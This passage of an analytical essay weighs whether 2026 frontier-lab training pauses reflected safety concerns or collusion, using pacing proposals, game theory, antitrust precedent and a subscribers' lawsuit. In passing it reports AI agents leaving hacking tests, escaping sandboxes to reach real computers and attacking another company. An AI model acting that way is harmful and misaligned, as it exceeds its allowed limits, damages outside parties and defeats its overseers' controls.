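2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research.
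3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

OpenAI's July halt looks like this scheme without the third step, because no other lab had promised to stop with it.

OpenAI's Charter makes a vaguer promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Felstead points out that the Charter never defines a safety-conscious project or says how close it must be, so OpenAI could hardly break the promise.

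In the first step of Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators confirm that each lab keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any pacing commitment and compares it to the way bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. In the second step, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He admits this would need government support because some of it is legally difficult. The third step extends coordination to authoritarian governments as far as possible.

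In his November essay, he proposes writing much of this into a US law. The five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The speed limit is the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model in its research, and an agency could lengthen that wait substantially.

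Amodei also writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that obeying the new law should not protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care. States could go further than the federal law in most areas. Both provisions weaken the suspicion that Anthropic wants regulation mainly to protect itself from juries and state legislatures.

Lifland supports the testing and the evaluators, but disagrees with Amodei about what to limit. Amodei would block models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities, while Lifland would cap the compute that labs use for AI research. A cap would be easier to enforce, because officials could count chips without judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international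 deal is probably necessary. The White House has taken a small step toward one, according to Amodei, by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The standards body Hassabis suggested would give labs a common place to define tests and thresholds. In other industries, such bodies usually write the standards and leave enforcement to customers, insurers and governments. The body could define what triggers a slowdown and how to check that labs comply, but it would need help penalizing labs that don't.

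The only agreement the labs have signed is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The two-page text describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards.

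| Proposal | Limit | Trigger | Who checks | Penalty | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett (2023) | Work on dangerous models and similar ones | A failed test | Evaluators, in some versions a shared auditor | From public pressure to legal sanctions | Models meet safety thresholds |
| Amodei's proposed law (2026) | Use of new models in AI research; dangerous training and releases | A much stronger model, or an unacceptable risk | Embedded evaluators, licensed testers, government | Government can block a model; lawsuits | 60 to 90 days for the wait, or longer; otherwise when safeguards catch up |
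| White House Accord (2026) | None on speed | None | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | None | Nothing to end |

The accord provides for a lot of checking but doesn't limit how fast the labs can go. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is therefore poor evidence of a joint retreat, although its auditors could help if the labs later agreed on a limit.

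### Why each lab has a reason to cheat

Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other labs but that competitors might refuse, according to a Bloomberg report that Siddiqui relays. A simple game shows why they might refuse. Each quarter, two equally strong labs choose whether to race or slow down, and invented numbers represent how well each lab does that quarter.

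| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows | 6 for each | 0 for the lab, 10 for the rival |
| Lab races | 10 for the lab, 0 for the rival | 3 for each |

If the two labs choose only once whether to race or slow down, they face a prisoner's dilemma, and both will race. If its rival slows down, a lab gets 10 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 3 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better either way, so each lab ends up with 3, when both could have had 6 by slowing down together.

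Real labs compete again every quarter, so a lab that cheats now can lose later. Suppose each lab slows down as long as the other does, but races forever once it catches the other cheating. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a lab values a payoff next quarter compared with the same payoff this quarter. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next quarter is worth 9 now.

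- A lab that keeps the agreement gets 6 every quarter. The total value is 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + …, which equals 6 / (1 − δ).
- A lab that cheats gets 10 once and 3 in every later quarter. The total value is 10 + 3δ / (1 − δ).

The lab will keep the agreement if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 6 ≥ 10 − 7δ, so δ must be at least (10 − 6) / (10 − 3) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

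If the rival needs three quarters to discover the cheating, the lab that cheats gets 10 in each of those quarters before its payoff drops to 3. The condition becomes 6 ≥ 10 − 7δ³, so δ³ must be at least 4/7 and δ at least 0.83. The longer a lab can hide its cheating, the more it has to value future payoffs to keep cooperating.

An interest rate of 8% a year gives a quarterly δ of about 0.98, so interest alone would hardly matter. But labs may also discount the future because the race could end soon, for example if one of them gains a decisive lead. If they put the chance of the race ending at 20% each quarter, δ falls to about 0.78. An agreement would then survive if labs could detect cheating within two quarters, but not if it took three.

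Embedded evaluators could shorten that time. A rival that relies on public information may learn of a forbidden training run only when the model goes on sale, months after the run began. An embedded evaluator could notice it within weeks. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a weaker kind of mutual checking, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. According to Felstead's 2025 paper, they tested only public models, so the tests could not have revealed a secret run.

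An evaluator could also tell the other labs whether each lab is complying, without revealing trade secrets. But the labs would have to trust the evaluator, and a lab might hide a training run in a partner's data centre or describe it as something else. Evaluators in Anthropic's offices can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing. Until its rivals accept evaluators too, Anthropic's evaluators help make its promises believable but don't protect it from being overtaken.

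Labs outside the agreement make cheating more tempting. If a Chinese lab keeps racing and takes some of the benefit of the slowdown, slowing together might be worth only 4 to each American lab. The required δ then rises from 0.57 to (10 − 4) / (10 − 3), or about 0.86, even if the American labs catch cheating at once. If slowing together is worth less than 3, the agreement will fail however patient the labs are.

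The threat to race forever isn't entirely believable either. After a few quarters of getting 3, both labs would want to go back to getting 6, and a lab that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from cheating. A false alarm could also end an agreement that everyone was keeping, which is another reason to have evaluators check suspicions before anyone retaliates.

### A lab that fears its own model

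All of this assumes that a lab would like to race and holds back only because of what its rival might do. Racing is less attractive if the lab expects its own model to cause harm. If the expected harm is *h*, racing alone is worth 10 − *h* to the lab and racing together is worth 3 − *h*. The rival's model may be dangerous too, but the lab can't change that by slowing down, so that danger doesn't affect its choice.

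| Expected harm *h* | What the lab does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps an agreement if δ is at least 0.57 |
| 2 | Keeps an agreement if δ is at least 0.29 |
| Between 3 and 4 | Slows if the rival races, but is tempted to race if the rival slows |
| Above 4 | Slows whatever the rival does |

Moderate fear makes an agreement easier to keep, because the required δ, (4 − *h*) / 7, falls as *h* rises. With enough fear, a lab would pause without an agreement. OpenAI may have been in that position in July, when its agents had just attacked another company and it could not be sure that they wouldn't do it again. Repairs would then reduce *h* until racing looked attractive again, so in the model one lab pauses briefly and resumes once the repairs are done. Amodei describes the extreme case in his November essay, where he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

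The arithmetic is the same if *h* is a commercial cost. A lab that needs its chips for customers, or expects little from its next run, also gains less by racing and may slow down alone. So when a lab stops alone, outsiders can infer that racing had become unattractive, but they have to look at incidents, repairs and chip use to find out why.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

In the United States, the main obstacle to an open agreement is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without asking whether the companies had a good reason. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are usually treated this way, and a joint pause could look like a limit on output, because competitors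 would be promising not to develop or sell certain products.

Felstead finds that the legal risk depends heavily on how the labs pause. Alaga and Schuett offered four versions of their scheme:

- If each lab decides for itself, under public pressure at most, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
- If the labs sign a contract with each other, a court might condemn it automatically.
- If each lab signs separately with the same auditor, it has a better argument for the rule of reason. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, much as under a direct agreement.
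- If a law requires the pause, obeying it is not a conspiracy.

The commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that keep labs to a slowdown would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement. The law Amodei proposed in November would solve this problem, but only if Congress passes it.

The labs could not count on safety as a defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

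Frontier AI may be different, since the worst harms would fall on people who never bought anything from the labs. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a pause that begins with a failed test and has independent monitoring. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation. Successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the plan.

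Authorities have also pursued carmakers for holding back technology together. In January 1969, the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, partly by agreeing not to install them before a common date. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

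These precedents are imperfect because the carmakers held back equipment that would have made their products cleaner, while the labs would be holding back capabilities that might make theirs more dangerous. But the European case concerned only technical development, not prices, which makes it much like a pact to slow AI research. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as discussing quality standards for the cleaning fluid. By the same logic, labs could probably develop safety tests together more easily than agree on a maximum speed for research.

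### The argument over a waiver

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Scripps News reported both remarks in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), about the suit that chatbot subscribers brought in September. Both men may be right. Labs can already repair their own training environments and can probably share news of incidents or test each other's models, but a binding promise to train more slowly is legally much riskier.

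The idea of an exemption predates Amodei's September essay. In August, Just Security published a proposal for a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point earlier that year secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. Lawfare suggests modelling a law on the existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

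The government's competition officials were sceptical. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask both for more regulation and for permission to agree on limits among themselves. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they wanted as broad. "Moat-digging" means building defences against competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request "a ruse".

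Ferguson's objection is fair if the labs want the exemption instead of a law, since a law that set the limits would leave them little to agree on. But a lab that didn't expect a law soon could sincerely ask for both. The scope of the exemption matters more than the request, because permission to agree on release dates could be worth billions to a cartel, while permission to share test results would be of little use to one.

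The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competing labs need special protection to slow down together. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most wanted to avoid an exemption. The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that guidance from the authorities would help. One expert suggested working through a standards organisation, which would suit Hassabis's idea. American law already gives such organisations some protection, but it doesn't cover their member companies.

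Several experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop a state or a customer from suing. One expert thought even the rule of reason might help labs less than they hope, because *Professional Engineers* may prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Another was willing to consider an antitrust exemption, fearing a slippery slope if labs coordinated without formal permission.

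Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that labs have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission may soon issue new guidance. They are updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

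One of the Chamber's experts warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had raised a similar worry about AI labs, saying that cooperation for good purposes must not "provide cover" for practices that harm consumers. This suspicion is reasonable and is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow, but it doesn't establish whether the labs were already coordinating in 2026.

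### What a secret joint retreat would take

If the labs had secretly agreed to retreat for commercial reasons, they would have needed most of what an open agreement requires. They would have had to decide what each lab would stop and for how long, bring in every rival that could take their customers, and find a way to catch cheats, all without contracts, courts or outside evaluators. In game theory terms, secrecy makes such a pact weaker, because labs that can't inspect each other take longer to discover cheating.

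More people would also have to keep quiet. If 100 employees knew of the pact and each had a 1% chance of revealing it (both numbers are invented), the chance that at least one did would be 63%. The US Justice Department and the European Commission offer leniency to the first member that reports a cartel, so a lab could escape the worst penalties by exposing the others, as Daimler did.

The public record looks very different from a joint slowdown. OpenAI stopped training while Anthropic was selling competing models, Anthropic delayed its next model after OpenAI had resumed, and Google, Meta and xAI announced no pause. Coxon, who according to Siddiqui had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained of recklessness, whereas a witness to a secret slowdown would have complained that the labs were holding back. If the labs already had a pact, they took a strange risk by publicly asking competition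 officials for permission to make one, though a cartel might also want to legalise what it was already doing.

Labs that retreated separately would have needed none of this coordination. OpenAI could have stopped training because it was short of chips, and Anthropic could have postponed a run because its chips weren't ready, without either knowing the other's reasons. Each company would only have had to keep its reason secret among the few people who knew it. Critics who suspect a commercial motive therefore have a more plausible case if they accuse each lab separately, but they would need evidence for each pause.

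## Can labs slow down in step without an agreement?

Competitors often do the same thing at about the same time without arranging it, because they have the same customers, costs and dangers. Lawyers call this parallel conduct. AI subscriptions are an example. OpenAI started selling a $200-a-month plan in December 2024. Anthropic offered one at the same price the following April, Google charged about $250 for its version in May, and xAI charged $300 in July. They didn't need to coordinate, since each company could see that heavy users were paying OpenAI ten times the price of its ordinary plan. Labs could pause training at similar times in much the same way, and an outsider could easily mistake that for a pact.

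### What the labs have in common

Frontier labs buy chips from the same few makers and sell similar services, so a chip shortage or a fall in demand would give all of them a reason to train less. They also hire from one another. Coxon, for example, worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) explains that organisations in one field grow alike because laws and powerful partners push them in the same direction, they copy each other when unsure what works, and their professional staff have similar training.

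Some of the powerful partners are shared investors. Siegler points out that Microsoft and Amazon each have large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In the game described earlier, a lab that races while its rival slows down gains 4 and costs the rival 6. An investor with 10% of each lab gains 0.4 on one and loses 0.6 on the other, so it would prefer that both slow down. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, estimates that shared shareholders had a similar effect on American airlines, raising fares on the average route by 3% to 7%. Other economists dispute that result.

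But Microsoft and Amazon also rent computing capacity to the labs, so they earn more when the labs train more. They also can't order a pause at Anthropic, where the founders control most of the votes. So shared ownership may give investors a reason to welcome a slowdown, but it's weak evidence that they caused one.

A government can slow every lab at once. Siegler wrote in August that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, which would give each company a reason to hold back its next model until it knew the rules. An insurer that covered several labs could have had a similar effect if it had demanded better sandboxes after the Hugging Face attack. The labs would then have had to make the same repairs in the same weeks without speaking to each other, though there is no public sign that any insurer demanded this.

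### Four routes to the same pause

The simplest way for labs to slow down together without an agreement is to react to the same shock. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second crash of that new model in less than five months. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European regulator the day after, and the United States a day later. They needed no agreement because they were all worried about the same aircraft. The Hugging Face attack could have been a shock of this kind. Only one company's agents were responsible, but labs that train their models in similar ways had reason to fear similar failures. MIT Technology Review treats the attack as the background to the September calls for a slowdown.

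Labs can slow down in step by imitating each other. A lab may pause because a competitor has and carrying on would look reckless. Anthropic came under this kind of pressure in August, after OpenAI disclosed its halt. But Anthropic had probably switched off its own risky exercises by then, so the pressure may explain its announcement better than its pause. It could still have copied the pause itself, since Altman had mentioned OpenAI's by 30 July.

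A lab can also treat a rival's pause as evidence of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic sees a 20% chance that current training methods are seriously unsafe. It believes that OpenAI, which has its own private test results, has a 70% chance of pausing if they are unsafe and a 10% chance if they aren't. When OpenAI pauses, the odds of danger rise from 1:4 to 7:4, and Anthropic's estimate rises to 64%. If Anthropic stops whenever it thinks danger is more likely than not, it will now stop, even though nothing has gone wrong in its own sandboxes. If a third lab with equally good tests keeps training, the estimate falls back to 37%. Google, Meta and xAI announced no pauses, so a lab reading its rivals this way in 2026 would have had mixed evidence.

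Commercial motives make the signal much weaker. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is also a 40% chance that OpenAI would have paused that month for business reasons, whatever its tests showed. The chance of OpenAI pausing is then 82% if the methods are unsafe and 46% if they are safe. A pause would raise Anthropic's estimate that the methods are unsafe only from 20% to 31%, and Anthropic would keep training. A lab that disguised a cutback as a safety measure would therefore do some harm even if nobody proved the deception, because rivals would take less notice of the next real warning.

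The remaining route is a tacit understanding, in which each lab holds back because it expects the others to do the same and expects them to race if it doesn't. The payoffs of the repeated game are the same with or without a signed contract, but without one the labs have no easy way to arrive at those expectations.

Tacit restraint is easiest when there are few competitors and each can see what the others are doing. Petrol station owners can see each other's prices from the road. Labs can't see each other's training runs, so they would find it much harder, but they have begun to publish more. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case* (1997), by Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard, examines how publication affected Denmark's ready-mixed concrete market. The country's competition authority had started publishing the prices that firms actually charged, hoping that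 customers would bargain harder. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because the firms could now see when a competitor gave a discount. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December could similarly help labs that wanted to slow down together, if the curves measured loss on the same text. Labs would also be able to see from them when they had to speed up.

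There is little sign that the labs had reached such an understanding by December. OpenAI and Anthropic both released strong new models that autumn, and METR found that both companies were progressing faster than in earlier years, so any tacit restraint had little effect.

### How much does timing show?

Suppose three labs each pause in 10% of months, independently of one another. The probability that all three pause in a given month is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is about once in 83 years. An outsider who saw this would be right to suspect that the pauses were connected.

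Now suppose that a shock, such as a frightening incident, comes in 10% of months and gives each lab an 80% chance of pausing. Those months contribute 8 percentage points to each lab's overall pause rate. To keep that rate at 10%, each lab must pause in about 2.2% of the other months.

| | No connection | Common shock | Agreement to pause together |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often each lab pauses | 10% of months | 10% | 10% |
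| How often two given labs coincide | 1% | 6.4% | 10% |
| How often all three coincide | 0.1% | 5.1% | 10% |

Almost all of the 5.1% comes from months with a shock, when the probability that all three labs pause is 0.8³, or 51%. Each lab still decides separately and pauses as often as before, but all three pause at the same time about 51 times as often.

The last column assumes that the labs pause only by agreement and always together. A triple pause is then 100 times as likely under an agreement as among unconnected labs, which would be very strong evidence of an agreement. But it is only about twice as likely as among labs exposed to the same shocks. Someone who had thought an agreement and a common shock equally probable would now put the probability of an agreement at about 66%, based on the timing alone.

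Knowing whether anything happened that month helps much more. The three labs in the middle column would all pause in about one of every 91,000 months without a shock, so a simultaneous pause with no visible trigger would need another explanation. After a shock, they would all pause that month about half the time. A pact could at most double that rate, and only if the labs had agreed to pause after every incident. If they had instead agreed on dates without regard to incidents, a pause right after one would be evidence against such a pact.

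### Did the 2026 pauses coincide?

The training pauses mostly came at different times. Between July and November, OpenAI had some training on hold in every month except November, as far as is known, and Anthropic did in August and November. They overlapped only in August. One month was the smallest overlap possible, because Anthropic paused in two months and OpenAI had only one month without a known pause. Two labs and five months are too few to prove much, but the record doesn't show a series of labs stopping together.

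Even in August, each company was dealing with incidents involving its own models. At both companies a model had left a hacking test and reached real computers, but one would expect similar incidents at labs that train and test in similar ways.

Different dates don't fully rule out coordination, because competitors can take turns. Companies that rig bids for public contracts sometimes rotate the winner so that nobody loses out for long. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for about six weeks in total, and then Anthropic put off its next model by at least six weeks, which looks a bit like each lab giving up the same amount in turn. But OpenAI's halts in July and September both followed security failures, and labs don't plan failures like a sandbox escape. To be taking turns, OpenAI would have had to invent or exaggerate those failures, and outsiders have confirmed the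 first of them.

The calls for a general slowdown came much closer together than the pauses did. Three of Amodei's rivals backed his essay within hours, and the obvious explanation for the timing is that they had all just read it. Subscribers sued within a week, raising the legal question of whether people who respond to a public proposal in this way have agreed to carry it out.

### Where US law draws the line

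The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade covers agreements, so companies that decide separately don't break it, however similar their decisions are. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the owner of a suburban Baltimore cinema sued film distributors that had all refused to supply it with first-run films. Each distributor said it had its own reasons to prefer the big downtown cinemas. The jury believed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict, holding that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. This is true even when each company knows what the others are doing and takes it into account, which lawyers call conscious parallelism.

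*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) made such cases harder to start. Telephone and internet subscribers accused the regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. They cited the head of one company, Qwest, who had said that competing in another's territory "might be a good way to turn a quick dollar" but that this didn't make it right. The Supreme Court held that the complaint should be dismissed because each company could have had its own reasons to stay in its own territory. Plaintiffs must offer facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand the defendants' internal documents.

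Courts call such facts plus factors. Common ones are a shared motive to conspire, behaviour that would hurt a company unless its competitors did the same, and signs of direct contact, such as meetings followed by a sudden change of course. In *Musical Instruments* (2015), a case about guitar prices, the federal appeals court that covers California held that attending the same trade group meetings, where competitors exchange information and argue for strategies, does not suggest an illegal agreement. It also said that acting against one's own interest may suggest an agreement in an extreme case, where no reasonable company would take the risk without advance assurance from its competitors.

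Companies can also reach an illegal agreement without a meeting or a signature. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors and demanded that they make other cinemas charge at least 25 cents for evening showings of good films. Each distributor could see that the other seven had received the same letter, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy, because the distributors knew he was inviting them to act together and they took part.

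The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for inviting a competitor to collude, even if the competitor doesn't accept. In 2010 it accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor, Budget, to raise its prices, partly through remarks that U-Haul's chief executive made on a public call with investors. U-Haul settled. The commission used its power against unfair methods of competition, which private plaintiffs don't have. It could therefore challenge a rejected invitation to slow AI, but subscribers couldn't sue on the same basis.

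Amodei's essay is harder to classify than the remarks about truck rentals because a proposal for safety rules has an obvious audience beyond competitors, and much of the essay was addressed to governments. Since *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court has protected companies that lobby the government together, even if the law they want would harm their competitors. The protection doesn't cover a private deal that companies carry out while they wait for the law.

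### The subscribers' suit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's lab is now called, in a federal court in Northern California on 18 September. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent everyone in the country who pays for any of these products. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they make a single claim under the Sherman Act and ask for triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

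They argue that the labs reached it openly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, quotes their description of a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The subscribers have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and rely on executives' statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the complaint covers these events:

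| Date (2026) | What the subscribers allege |
|---|---|
| July | Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and company representatives begin to meet regularly |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for industry-wide limits. Musk writes "Dario is right" within about an hour, and Altman and Hassabis also express support |
| 14 September | Altman says AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" |
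| 15 September | OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been working together for several weeks |

The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei showed he knew the plan was legally risky when he asked for an antitrust waiver, and that Altman showed intent when he said OpenAI wouldn't wait. The argument about Amodei seems weak, because a company that asks for permission in public may be trying to obey the law. Altman's remark is more awkward for OpenAI, but the sentence the Associated Press quotes is about starting "the work of providing this confidence" in safety, which doesn't have to mean training more slowly.

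Whether the labs had an agreement depends largely on what the rivals accepted. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," which could express a shared opinion without being an agreement to act. He did commit OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, but that step was embedded evaluators, who check a lab's work without limiting how fast it trains. Nobody publicly named a rate, a date or a penalty. Courts don't require detailed terms to find an agreement, as *Interstate Circuit* shows, but the distributors in that case at least knew what the manager wanted them to do.

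Lehane's confirmation is the most useful part of the record for the subscribers, since it shows direct contact between three competitors. It doesn't show what they talked about. The contact would probably help the labs' defence if they shared test methods and news of incidents, but it could decide the case against them if they discussed how long to hold back their next models. The claim against SpaceXAI looks the weakest, because Lehane did not name it and it has announced no slowdown.

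The subscribers must also show harm. They argue that someone who pays an unchanged monthly fee for models that improve more slowly gets less for the money, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. Small losses add up in a class action. To use invented numbers, if a slowdown made a $20 plan worth 5% less, each of 50 million subscribers would lose $1 a month, and tripled damages over six months would come to $900 million. But the plaintiffs admit that an agreement made in September would not yet have affected the models on sale. The new models released in October and November, along with METR's measurements, make it even harder to show that customers got slower progress.

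The Associated Press reported on 19 September that none of the four companies had immediately responded to its request for comment. By 3 October they had received the complaint but had not answered it in court. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The first case conference is scheduled for 23 December. Companies sued in this way usually start by asking the judge to dismiss the case, and *Twombly* would be the obvious precedent to cite.

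The suit offers little support for the claim that the pauses were a cover. Stan notes that the subscribers don't call the safety concerns fake. They also don't object to a lab slowing down on its own or to labs asking Congress for rules. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. Good intentions don't excuse an illegal agreement, so the subscribers could win even if every executive was sincere. They could also lose even if every pause was a disguised cutback, provided each lab acted independently.

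### When a sacrifice counts against a lab

Giving up money to pause is the best available evidence that a lab was sincere. In an antitrust case, the same sacrifice is a "plus factor", or circumstantial evidence of collusion, because a company that acts against its own commercial interest may be relying on its competitors to do the same. Amodei's statement that Anthropic had often given up revenue for its mission helps rebut critics who suspect a hidden cutback, but the subscribers' lawyers could quote it to support their collusion claim. If Anthropic instead told the court that its delay was good for business, it would weaken that claim but support the critics' suspicion.

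A lab's sacrifice suggests collusion if it makes sense only when competitors match it, since the lab then recovers its losses through weaker competition. If the lab has no way to recover them, the sacrifice suggests sincerity. An outsider can often tell the two apart by checking whether the lab stopped before it could count on others to do the same, and what it did when they carried on.

| How the lab paused | Evidence of sincerity | Evidence of an agreement |
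|---|---|---|
| Alone, at a cost, after an incident | Strong | Points away from one |
| Alone, at a cost, without an incident | Moderate | Weak, unless a competitor repays it later |
| Together with rivals, at a cost, without an incident | Unclear | Strong |
| When pausing was profitable anyway | Weak | Points away from one |

OpenAI's July halt belongs in the first row because its competitors kept selling their models and no other lab had promised to join. If OpenAI had stopped as part of a pact, it would have had good reason to complain or resume for good when its partners kept training, but it stopped again in September. The September halt is harder to place because OpenAI was short of chips for customers at the time, and the less it gave up by stopping, the closer the halt comes to the last row. None of the 2026 pauses fits the third row, which is the one the subscribers would most like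 to find.

Anthropic's November delay belongs in the second row, and lawyers on both sides could use it. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, so the subscribers could suggest that it expected its competitors to delay in return. But they would need evidence that it did, and by early December no competitor had announced a matching delay. Anthropic was also already a defendant in their suit when it announced the delay, and a company with a secret pact to slow down would have had strong reason not to draw attention to a slowdown then.

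A documented danger weakens the case that labs agreed to pause, because it gives each lab its own reason to stop. In July, OpenAI risked another attack on another company, and the lawsuits and loss of customers that might follow, so stopping made sense whatever Google or Anthropic did. Since *Matsushita* (1986), plaintiffs who reach the evidence stage have had to present evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. That is difficult when each company can point to its own break-in. A lab that pauses partly to avoid being sued is acting out of self-interest, but the danger is still its real reason for pausing.

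An incident could explain why several labs pause training in the same month. There would be more reason for suspicion if they all chose to pause for the same length of time, restarted on the same day, or were joined by a lab with no similar weakness, because the incident wouldn't explain any of these. In 2026, OpenAI's halts lasted two weeks and about four weeks, and Anthropic switched some training environments back on while others still needed repairs.
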